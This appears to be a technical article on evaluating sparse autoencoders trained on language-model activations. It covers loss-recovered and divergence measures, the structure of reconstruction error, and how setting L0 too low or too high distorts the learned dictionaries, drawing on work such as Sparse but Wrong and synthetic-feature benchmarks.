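A measure based on the model's predictions avoids having to decide which directions matter, because the rest of the model decides. The usual one is loss recovered. Suppose the clean loss is 2.5, the loss with the activation set to zero is 12.5, and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.7. Then

$$1 - \frac{2.7 - 2.5}{12.5 - 2.5} = 98\%$$

If we replace the activation with its mean instead of zero and the loss is 7.5, the same reconstruction recovers only 96% of the loss. The February post divides the excess loss by the clean loss and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 92%. The excess loss is 0.2 in all three cases.

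Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the mean activation is a better baseline than zero. As L0 approaches zero, an autoencoder can output only its bias, which will be close to the mean activation. Loss recovered then tends to zero if the baseline is the mean, but to a positive number if the baseline is zero. Within one layer of one model, though, changing the baseline changes the values of loss recovered but not the ranking of autoencoders.

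The baseline matters a great deal when comparing different sites in a model, as the losses that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list for layer 20 of Gemma 7B show. The clean loss is 2.54. Zeroing the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, raises the loss drastically, while zeroing the output of the layer's MLP or attention component has little effect. The last column of this table shows what an excess loss of 0.02 would score at each site.

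| Site in layer 20 | Loss when zeroed | Loss recovered at an excess of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 99.9% |
| MLP output | 2.69 | 86% |
| Attention output | 2.57 | 33% |

Zeroing activations can also produce a higher loss than uniform guessing. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 12.45, while zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 gives 30.36. With zeroing as the baseline, a reconstruction that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still recover 64% of the loss.

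Loss recovered can exceed 100%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw this at the attention output of Gemma's layer 27, where replacing the activation with its mean lowered the loss on their data. They attribute this to a mismatch between their data and Gemma's training data.

### Damage as lost training compute

Gao and colleagues make the excess loss easier to interpret by converting it into training compute. A language model's loss falls fairly predictably with more training compute. They therefore take the loss with the reconstruction in place, find the compute $C'$ that would train an ordinary model to the same loss, and report $C'/C$, where $C$ is the compute used to train the original model.

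Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zeroing. With it inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The second figure looks worse because reducing loss near the end of training takes a lot of compute. If loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, the increase from 2.5 to 2.7 in the example above would correspond to training with 21% of the compute.

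The conversion requires a curve of loss against compute, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Two models with the same loss can also make different mistakes. A smaller model tends to lack rare knowledge, while a damaged large model might still have that knowledge but fail at something else.

### Loss and divergence

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability given to the correct next token. Suppose the model gives 50% to the correct token, 49% to a second token and 1% to a third, and the reconstruction swaps the second and third. The loss stays at 0.69, so loss recovered is 100%, even though the model's predictions have changed a lot. KL divergence, which compares the whole distributions, is 1.87.

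KL divergence measures how far the predictions moved, whether they got better or worse. In an unusual result from *ScopeSAE* (2026), the autoencoder at $k = 64$ had a normalised error of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for TopK, and a KL divergence 4.5 times as high, but its excess loss was negative. The model therefore predicted text better with the reconstruction than with its own activation. According to the paper, the method discards parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction, so the higher error and divergence are expected and do not indicate a bad reconstruction.

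That may well be how the method works. But an autoencoder is normally meant to explain what the model computes, including its mistakes, and a reconstruction that improves the predictions has changed that computation. Excess loss can also be negative without any such mechanism, as it was at Gemma's layer 27.

### When small errors matter and large ones don't

There is a simple reason why the two kinds of measure can disagree. When the error is small, the effects on the predictions are approximately

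$$\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x) \approx -\mathbb{E}[g \cdot e], \qquad \text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^\top F e\big]$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x$, and the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each direction. Squared error weights all directions equally. An autoencoder trained to reduce it will spend its few active latents where activations vary most, and can drop a direction of low variance almost for free, even if the model's predictions depend heavily on it. The first formula also shows how the excess loss can be negative, while KL never is.

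The measures agree well within a single family of autoencoders. Gao and colleagues found that mean squared error has a clean power-law relationship with both KL divergence and excess loss when only the width varies. The relationship does not hold when $k$ changes at test time, and it differs between architectures. At equal squared error, TopK autoencoders gave a lower loss than the alternatives.

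Squared error and KL divergence differ most for end-to-end autoencoders, which are trained to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions instead of the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) notes that these autoencoders generally have a high squared error and a low divergence. Such an autoencoder may produce the right output through a different computational path in the model, so one variant also penalises errors in later layers.

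### Are the errors worse than noise?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that reconstruction errors in GPT-2 small are "pathological". Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. This suggested that autoencoders make systematic errors that the model is unusually sensitive to.

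The result depends on how the random directions are chosen. Gurnee drew them uniformly from the whole space, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model is less sensitive to perturbations that don't match this pattern. Lee and Heimersheim therefore drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved the activation along the difference between the two. Using differences between pairs of real activations gave nearly the same results.

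An earlier attempt at a fairer comparison moved the activation directly towards another activation. This partly subtracts the original activation, which does a lot of damage by itself, so Lee and Heimersheim kept the original out of both of their baselines.

The reconstruction errors were mostly not unusual compared with the new baselines. At layer 6, a reconstruction caused about as much divergence as a matched random change of equal size, for autoencoders with a range of L0 values. Results varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

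So errors seem to do about as much damage as other changes along directions in which activations really vary. This is expected if an autoencoder mostly fails by missing features, because the difference between two activations is also a sum of feature directions. Still, Gurnee's observation means that a reconstruction with an explained variance of 0.9 harms the model's predictions more than the same amount of evenly spread noise, so testing the model's robustness to such noise will underestimate the damage from the missing 10%.

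*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved an activation gradually towards a target and recorded the step at which the model's output changed fastest. This was about step 52 for real activations, step 53 for reconstructions of real activations, and step 65 for random ones. On this test, reconstructions affect GPT-2 in nearly the same way as real activations, with a small loss of information.

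### What the error contains

If a dictionary lacks a feature, that feature's contribution becomes part of the error. When the feature directions are perpendicular, a linear map can compute this contribution from the activation. For instance, if $x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the dictionary contains only $w_1$, the error is $f_2 w_2 = (w_2 w_2^\top)\,x$. An error that a linear map can predict from $x$ may therefore consist of features that the autoencoder has not learned.

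Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation $x$ to the error $e$ for public autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 150,000 activations to fit the map and another 97,000 to check it. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error, with less explained in wider dictionaries and at higher L0. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variance in squared length.

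The map must do more than undo shrinkage, because the cosine similarity between the predicted error and $x$ was only about 0.5. If the map only undid shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as $x$, since $\hat{x} = 0.9x$, for example, leaves an error of $0.1x$.

Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part of $e$ that the map cannot predict. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, with L0 held fixed, widening the dictionary reduced only the linear part of the error, while the nonlinear part remained a roughly constant share of the total variance of $x$. At other layers, the nonlinear share seemed to fall somewhat with width, though few autoencoders were available to check. A floor on nonlinear error would be consistent with an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues. Their curves of error against width were described much better with a constant term that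 widening does not reduce, and they speculated that activations contain some unstructured noise.

Several experiments suggest that the two parts differ in kind:

- New autoencoders trained on each part did better on the linear error, leaving 54% of its variance unexplained, against 59% for the nonlinear error. Their latents were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable.
- A more powerful encoder, which searched for a better code of the same L0 using the same dictionary, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.
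- Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

Error that the test labels "nonlinear" may not be nonlinear, because superposition alone can prevent a linear map from predicting it. Suppose independent features of equal variance lie along the three directions at 120° in a plane, and an autoencoder rebuilds the first two features perfectly but lacks the third. The error is exactly $f_3 w_3$, which is linear in the missing feature. But the best linear map from $x$ explains only two thirds of the error's variance, because the other two features interfere, and the test would label the remaining third nonlinear. Such interference should shrink as the dictionary learns more features, so the flat nonlinear share in the middle layers is evidence that interference doesn't explain all of it.

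*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) adds support for the idea that the linearly predictable part of the error consists of missing features. It compares Gemma 2 9B autoencoders trained only on clinical text with those from Gemma Scope, which were trained on general text. The clinical autoencoders left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. This makes sense if a dictionary with a fixed number of latents can cover more of the features in a narrow subject. A fit score therefore depends on the evaluation text as well as the autoencoder, and a dictionary that does well on one corpus may miss many of the features in another.

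### Errors inside circuits

Reconstruction error causes problems when researchers trace how a model computes an answer. They represent the computation as a graph, or circuit, whose nodes are latents, and usually add error nodes for whatever the reconstructions leave out. The graph can then reproduce the model's output exactly on a given prompt, however poor the autoencoders are.

Shi and colleagues review a study by Marks and co-workers on subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M. Circuits of about 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour on the task, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable part of the circuit relied on these uninterpreted nodes.

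*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found the same dependence in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the error nodes destroyed the model's performance on a similar grammatical task, but restoring a narrow group of latents in later layers to their original values repaired it completely. The information in the errors therefore seems to end up in the latents of later autoencoders. One possible explanation is that a feature builds up over several layers, and an autoencoder trained on a single layer cannot detect it while it is half formed. The researchers tried to test this by training one dictionary across several layers but did not get past the training stage, so the explanation remains untested.

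## When too few or too many latents are active

Papers on new kinds of sparse autoencoder nearly always plot a reconstruction score, usually squared error or explained variance, against L0, with one curve per architecture. Error falls as L0 rises because a code with more active latents can carry more information about the activation. The architecture with the lowest error curve counts as the best.

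*The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a LessWrong post that accompanied the first version of *Sparse but Wrong*, describes two assumptions behind this reading. One is that, of two autoencoders with the same L0, the one with the lower error has the better dictionary. The other is that any reasonably small L0 is as valid as any other, so the choice depends only on how much error the user will tolerate.

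Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show in *Sparse but Wrong* that lowering L0 changes the directions in the dictionary as well as silencing some latents. The true L0 is the number of features active on an average input. When the autoencoder's L0 is below that number, a dictionary that mixes features can have a lower reconstruction error than the correct one.

### Why too few latents produce mixtures

The problem appears with just two features. Let their directions $w_0$ and $w_1$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose that only one latent may fire on each input. Among the inputs where feature 1 is present with strength 1, a share $q$ also contain feature 0 with strength 1.

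If the latent's decoder direction is $w_1$, it rebuilds the input perfectly when feature 0 is absent. When feature 0 is present, the reconstruction misses it completely, for a squared error of 1. The expected error is therefore $q$. If the direction is $w_1 + a\,w_0$ instead, the latent adds the same amount of $w_0$ every time, whether or not feature 0 is there. The expected error becomes

$$(1-q)\,a^2 + q\,(1-a)^2 = a^2 - 2qa + q$$

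This error is smallest at $a = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. Mixing lowers the error for every $q$ above zero. For $q = 0.4$, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.24, and for $q = 1$, which is the "dog" and "animal" case from the first section, it falls to zero. If two latents could fire, the correct directions would reconstruct all of these inputs exactly, so mixing would not reduce the error further.

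This calculation leaves out the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which adds the same vector to every reconstruction. Suppose feature 0 has no latent of its own and is present in a fraction $r$ of the inputs that lack feature 1. The best bias then contains $r\,w_0$, and the best mixing weight is $a = q - r$. So the latent for feature 1 picks up a positive component of $w_0$ if the two features occur together more often than chance, a negative one if they do so less often, and none if they are independent.

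Trained autoencoders follow this pattern. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five perpendicular features and a true L0 of 2, in which feature 0 was correlated with each of the other four. They trained autoencoders on it with an L0 of 1.8, an average of one latent too few for every five inputs. With a correlation of 0.4, the latents for features 1 to 4 all contained a positive component of feature 0. With −0.4, the component was negative, and with no correlation, the latents did not mix features. The mixing got worse as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

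### What the theorems cover

The paper also proves that mixing pays, for autoencoders that have no biases and share the same weights between encoder and decoder. The first theorem has two features and one active latent. In the accompanying example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and both features occur on another 40%. The correct direction leaves an expected error of 0.4, while a 60:40 mixture leaves 0.154. (The calculation above would give 0.2. Shared weights do better because the latent fires more strongly when both features are present.)

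The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features. Suppose we tilt latent $i$ of the correct dictionary towards the direction of feature $j$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. On inputs where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is active but latent $j$ is not selected, the tilt recovers a little of what the code had lost, and the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On all other inputs, the error rises at most in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough tilt, the decrease is larger than the increase, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum.

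Training can favor mixing features whenever some inputs have more than $k$ active features. If the average is 11, many inputs will have 12 or more, so training still favors mixing in a TopK autoencoder with $k = 11$. BatchTopK, the variant used in the toy experiments, can give those inputs additional latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to carry over to TopK because the two variants are so similar, but their theorem implies that the safe $k$ for TopK is closer to the largest number of active features than to the average.

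The theorem doesn't explain the negative mixtures. The gain is proportional to the product of two feature strengths, both positive, so without a bias the favoured tilt is always positive. This contradicts the paper's claim that a negative tilt reduces the error for anti-correlated features. The trained autoencoders probably behaved differently because of the bias, which the theorem leaves out.

### Fifty features, three values of L0

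A larger toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature is active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 is 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents at an L0 of 5, 11 and 18.

With 11 latents active, the autoencoder learned every feature exactly. With 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the most distorted. This fits the second theorem, in which the gain from tilting a latent depends on how often that latent fires while another active feature goes unrepresented. With 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct.

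Training at an L0 of 5 produced the mixed dictionary because it gave a lower loss than the correct one, not because training had gone wrong. When the researchers limited the correct dictionary to an average of 5 active latents per input, its mean squared error over 100,000 samples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed dictionary. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the mixed dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although their latents had almost nothing to do with the features.

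On the usual plot, then, the correct dictionary would look like an inferior architecture at any L0 well below 11. A new method that beats an old one at an L0 of 30 may have found better directions, or it may just be better at exploiting correlations. We can't tell which from the plot unless we know that 30 is high enough. In their later synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations between features raised explained variance but made the latents slightly worse at detecting individual features.

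### What goes wrong when too many fire

Above the true L0, the correct dictionary still has the lowest possible error. The trouble is that other dictionaries have it too. Suppose the dictionary contains $w_1$ and $w_2 - \tfrac12 w_1$, where the correct one would contain $w_1$ and $w_2$. An input with only feature 2 is then

$$w_2 = \left(w_2 - \tfrac12 w_1\right) + \tfrac12 w_1$$

The reconstruction is exact, both entries are positive, and a linear encoder can compute them. The only drawback is that one more latent must be active whenever feature 2 occurs without feature 1. There is room for this extra latent only when L0 is set above its true value, and the reconstruction error then does not favour $w_2$ over the wrong direction.

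When L0 is too high, many latents still keep the correct direction because the loss allows them to leave it but doesn't push them to. When L0 is too low, the loss pushes nearly every latent away from its feature at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that setting L0 too low is perhaps the worse mistake, although most researchers worry more about setting it too high. Their conclusion holds when L0 is moderately too high, but as L0 approaches the model dimension, the copying code becomes available and any latent can lose its correct direction.

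*l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier LessWrong post on the same problem, shows that setting $k$ too high and setting it too low damage different latents. It uses 20 features, about 5 of them active at a time, and gradually lowers $k$ from 10 to 2 during a single training run. While $k$ was too high, the latents for rare features were the least accurate. At 5, all 20 latents were correct. Below 5, the latents for common features began to go wrong. The example above suggests why rare features suffer first when $k$ is high: a wrong direction for a rare feature requires few additional firings, so a small surplus is enough to cover them.

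That run started with a high L0 and passed through the correct dictionary as L0 fell. Starting with L0 too low is riskier. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started some runs with L0 too high and others with it too low, then moved it linearly to 11 and held it there for the rest of training. They report that an L0 that is too low can leave an autoencoder permanently in a poor local minimum, and they recommend approaching the right value from above.

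### Detecting mixtures from the decoder

In a language model, a test for mixing has to work without a list of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the fact that a common feature tends to leak into many latents at the same time. Those latents then share a component, which makes their decoder directions more alike. With $v_i$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$, the decoder overlap is

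$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(v_i, v_j)\big|$$

The metric $c_{\text{dec}}$ is the mean absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, so computing it requires only the decoder weights. A third theorem in the paper gives the reasoning for this metric when the features are perpendicular. If latents $i$ and $j$ contain the same additional direction with weights $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i \gamma_j$, while that of the correct latents would be zero. The proposal is to train autoencoders at many values of L0 and look for the one with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$.

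In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest close to the true L0. The minimum stayed roughly there when the features were squeezed into 40 dimensions, so that their directions had to overlap. An autoencoder with only 25 latents cannot represent all 50 features. At best it can match the 25 most common ones, of which 7.6 are active on an average input, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest near an L0 of 7.6. A narrow dictionary therefore needs a lower L0 than a wide one trained on the same data. Even at 7.6, the latents contained some of the 25 missing features, because setting L0 correctly doesn't remove the hedging caused by a narrow dictionary.

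JumpReLU autoencoders gave a similar minimum, but their L0 unexpectedly did not change smoothly with the sparsity coefficient. It stayed near 11 over a wide range of coefficients, so at least in this toy model, a user with only a vague idea of the right setting would probably have ended up close to it.

A small amount of mixing between latents barely changes $c_{\text{dec}}$. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions have a mean absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. Adding one shared direction to all of them with weight 0.1 would raise $c_{\text{dec}}$ to about 0.019, which is easy to miss. A weight of 0.2 would raise it to about 0.040. Mixing that is not shared across the dictionary has hardly any effect on $c_{\text{dec}}$. If each latent in a dictionary of 32,768 were mixed with one partner of its own, only about one pair in 30,000 would have a higher cosine similarity as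 a result.

The floor of 0.017 also means that a dictionary of random directions gets an excellent score. A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ is therefore not evidence that the latents match real features, and the measure is useful only for comparing autoencoders trained in the same way at different values of L0. The theorem assumes that features are perpendicular. If a language model gives related concepts similar directions, the directions in the correct dictionary overlap somewhat, and a different dictionary might have the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$.

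### Gemma and Llama

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing. A sparse probe picks the few latents that best predict a label and fits a simple classifier to them. If latents are mixtures, a few of them should predict any single label poorly. The comparison uses F1 scores on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025).

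The BatchTopK autoencoders had 32,768 latents and were each trained on 500 million tokens, with three random seeds for every L0. At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, much as in the toy models. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat range. In both models, the elbow of the curve, where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to climb as L0 falls, was near an L0 of 200, and the probing scores also peaked there.

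An L0 of 200 is 0.6% of the dictionary and 9% to 10% of the model dimension in these two models. It is the top of the 20 to 200 range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparisons. Most public autoencoders listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most of the field's autoencoders are too sparse.

That may be right, but it extrapolates from three layers of one small model and one layer of another. The right L0 depends on width, as the 25-latent test shows, and presumably on the layer and the training text too. Because the two models have similar dimensions and their autoencoders have the same width, we can't tell from the results whether 200 reflects a fixed fraction of $d$, a fixed fraction of $m$, or a coincidence.

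The agreement with probing also has weaknesses. F1 balances precision against recall, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in their synthetic benchmark that a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision. F1 would therefore probably peak at a middle L0 even if the directions in the dictionary never changed. The researchers also changed how they read the curve, using the minimum in the toy models but the elbow in Gemma, and they judged the elbow by eye with the probing results beside it. Still, $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses no labels or activations, and its elbow did not have to fall where probing peaks, so the match in two different models is hard to dismiss.

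The L0 at which probing performance peaks is also only the best of those tested. An autoencoder at that L0 may still be a worse detector than a classifier trained directly on the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines performed about as well as autoencoders on several practical tasks, including finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

The closest thing to a replication so far comes from the same researchers, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. On the synthetic benchmark, with a true L0 of 34, they found that an L0 of about 25 suited most architectures. The autoencoders had only a quarter as many latents as the data had features, so the 25-latent test would predict a best L0 somewhat below 34.

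### Too low and too high at the same time

Another diagnostic is a histogram of the dot products of each activation (minus $b_{\text{dec}}$) with each decoder direction. Few features are present on any one input, so with a correct dictionary most of these projections should be close to zero. If the latents mix several features, activations from unrelated inputs will have positive or negative projections onto them, and the peak around zero will be wider.

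The first version of the paper, from August 2025, used a score based on these projections. The score is the projection at position $n \times b$ when all projections from a batch of $b$ activations are sorted from highest to lowest, with $n$ well above any plausible L0. It should be small in a good dictionary. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the score was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250, both for $n = 700$ and for $n = 10{,}000$. The later version replaced this score with $c_{\text{dec}}$, which does not require choosing $n$. Both measures respond to components that many latents share, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

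In the full histograms for layer 12, the peak around zero is wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, as expected, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it is narrower still, but there is also a large hump of projections above 10, which neither score picks up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at 750 some latents have become cleaner while others have become mixtures, so that L0 is still too low for the first group and already too high for the second.

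This is possible because BatchTopK uses one cut-off for all latents. Suppose that feature A typically has a strength of 2 and feature B a strength of 20. Because of overlap with other features, A's latent gets values of up to 1 when A is absent, and B's latent gets values of up to 4 when B is absent. The cut-off should therefore be between 1 and 2 for A's latent and between 4 and 20 for B's, so no shared cut-off suits both. A cut-off of 3, for example, is too high for A's latent, which never fires, and too low for B's, which sometimes fires when B is absent.

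JumpReLU suffers less, as expected given its separate thresholds. On the same layer, with 1 billion training tokens, its $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less at high L0 than BatchTopK's, and its probing scores fell much less. Its $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 250 to 300, compared with 200 for BatchTopK. Its thresholds spread further apart as L0 grew, which fits the explanation.

But the two methods also differ in training, because JumpReLU's thresholds receive gradients and can adapt together with the other weights, whereas BatchTopK's cut-off receives no gradients. To separate the two explanations, one would need to train an autoencoder with individual thresholds that don't receive gradients. It would also help to know which latents produce the hump, since a few latents aligned with directions of very large variance could perhaps create one without any mixing.

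### How much weight $c_{\text{dec}}$ can bear

In the 2025 version of their paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso presented their score as a way to determine the correct L0. In the 2026 version, they recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low, because some of the curves have broad minima. They also acknowledge that $c_{\text{dec}}$ matches probing imperfectly at high L0, and advise using both where labelled tasks exist. Where there are no labelled tasks, for example in models trained on biological or chemical data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ may be the only practical way to check whether L0 is too low.

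The other drawback is that finding the elbow takes a series of training runs, because each autoencoder gives only one point on the curve. For Gemma-2-2B, the 2025 version used 25 autoencoders in the L0 range from 10 to 250 alone, each trained on 500 million tokens.

An automatic search would avoid this by adjusting L0 during a single run. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried a version that starts with L0 too high. Every 100 steps, it changes L0 slightly, measures the change in $c_{\text{dec}}$, and uses the ratio of the two changes to estimate the gradient. A small bias towards lower values keeps L0 moving across the flat part of the curve. The search worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models. There, $c_{\text{dec}}$ responds to a change in L0 only after many steps and is noisy in the meantime, so the search easily overshoots. An autoencoder that has dropped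 below the right L0 may never recover.

### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, approach the choice differently. They treat an autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the best autoencoder is the one that needs the fewest bits at a given error. If each strength takes $B$ bits, the description length per token is at most about

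$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

Lowering L0 reduces the number of items to send. But keeping the error the same with fewer active latents usually requires a wider dictionary, which makes each item longer, so the shortest description tends to lie between the extremes. They illustrate this with GPT-2, using $B = 7$:

| Code for a GPT-2 activation | Active entries | Dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
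| Public autoencoder, layer 8 | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activation itself | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which is 7 times $\log_2 m$, but its own formula adds 7 and $\log_2 m$, which gives 2,006. With that figure, the autoencoder still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the comparison is also uneven, because the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing.

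*Interpretability as Compression* sets an acceptable reconstruction error, trains several autoencoders that meet it, and rounds their latent activations as coarsely as that error allows. It then adds up the entropies of each latent's rounded values and chooses the autoencoder with the lowest total, which gives the shortest description. In a test on images of handwritten digits, wide dictionaries with a low L0 contained almost whole digits, much like memorised examples, and narrow ones with a high L0 contained small fragments. The dictionary that gave the shortest description contained pen strokes that many digits could share. Strokes do seem the most natural parts of a digit, but this was judged by eye, and the result may not carry over to language model activations, which are very different from images of digits.

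Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method cannot choose an L0 for a given width. All the candidates must have about the same error, but at a fixed width the error changes with L0. The method instead chooses width and L0 together, which again takes a series of training runs.

Comparing description lengths at a fixed error can also favor the wrong dictionary, as the plot can. In the 50-feature model, suppose the acceptable squared error is 3. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary meets this limit with an error of 2.73, but the correct dictionary has an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary would need more active latents to meet the limit, which would lengthen its description, so the comparison could favor the mixed one.

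Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good dictionary. Suppose that features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0. If A and B are independent, it takes 0.95 bits per input compared with 0.94 for the two-latent dictionary, so description length correctly favors two latents. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, the three latents take only 0.69 bits, so description length favors them instead. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard the combined latent as justified in this case because it shortens the description. On the view behind *Sparse but Wrong*, it is a mistake if the language model represents A and B separately, however often they occur together. The two methods can therefore rate the same dictionary differently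 without either being in error, and their ratings differ most where features are strongly correlated.

### Other ways to set L0

Many researchers still choose a target range in advance. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trains autoencoders on the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations, with a target L0 of 20 to 50. It labels runs with L0s of 7,941 and 2,957 "too dense" and one with 7.5 "too sparse", and selects one with 31.4. The first two labels are surely right. But an L0 within the target range doesn't show that the range suits the data, and the evidence from Gemma and Llama gives more reason to doubt the low end than the high end.

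Letting the autoencoder choose the number of active latents for each input solves only part of the problem. *SoftSAE* (2026) trains a small network to predict a suitable $k$ for each input, which accounts for variation between inputs that TopK's fixed $k$ does not, but the user still has to set the average $k$.

Another family of methods, based on approximate feature activation, doesn't require setting L0 directly. These methods assume that the features are as close to perpendicular as possible and add latents until the norm of the code is about equal to the norm of the activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that this tends to give a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical. For example, in a comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), a method of this kind called Top-AFA settled at an L0 of about 1,184, while the other autoencoders had a target of about 380. Top-AFA explained 99.1%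 of the variance, more than any of the others, as expected with about three times as many active latents.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) keeps $k$ fixed but adds a sparsity penalty, and chooses the penalty's strength by measuring how monosemantic the latents are on validation data. Monosemanticity is closer to what researchers want than low reconstruction error is. However, the method accepts only penalties that don't increase reconstruction error. If $k$ is below the true L0, a cleaner dictionary may well have a higher error, and this condition would rule it out.

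*l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* suggests a way to manage without knowing the right value. It trains one autoencoder on two reconstruction errors at once, one computed with a low $k$ and one with a high $k$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{k_1} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{k_2}$$

Each term is meant to prevent the other's failure. Mixing correlated features no longer improves reconstruction at the higher $k$, and solutions that need extra latents have a higher loss at the lower $k$. In the 20-feature model with a true L0 of 5, using $k_1 = 4$, $k_2 = 8$ and $\lambda = 1$ reduced the mixing but did not remove it. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 recovered all the features. The only test was on this toy model, where the true features are known and anyone can check which $\lambda$ works. Choosing $\lambda$ for a language model would require some other evidence that the latents are right.

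## Tests on data with known features

In synthetic data, the true features are known, which is not the case for a language model. A researcher chooses the feature directions, decides how often and how strongly each feature fires, and adds up the active features to make each activation. The researcher then trains the autoencoder on the activations alone and checks whether L0, explained variance and the other diagnostics indicate what they are supposed to.

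The toy models with 5 and 50 features worked this way. Two studies from February 2026 used thousands of features represented in far fewer dimensions.

### Scoring a dictionary against the truth

Let $w_i$ be the direction of true feature $i$ and $v_j$ the decoder direction of latent $j$. The simplest score asks how close the nearest latent comes to each feature:

$$\text{recovery}(w_i) = \max_j \cos(w_i, v_j)$$

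A feature counts as recovered if this value is above a threshold such as 0.8. The threshold has to be well above the value expected by chance. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given feature.

Several features can share the same nearest latent, so a second score pairs latents with features one to one. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the average absolute cosine similarity under the best such pairing:

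$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |\cos(w_i, v_j)|$$

where $N$ is the number of true features. If the dictionary is narrower than the list of features, the unpaired features don't count against it. For example, suppose 4,096 latents have an MCC of 0.76 on data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. If the unpaired features match only by chance, the average recovery over all the features is about 0.29. Both numbers describe the same dictionary.

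Recovery and MCC do not depend on when a latent fires. As a control, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shuffles the decoder directions among the latents. This leaves both scores unchanged, although each latent now fires for one feature and adds the direction of another to the reconstruction.

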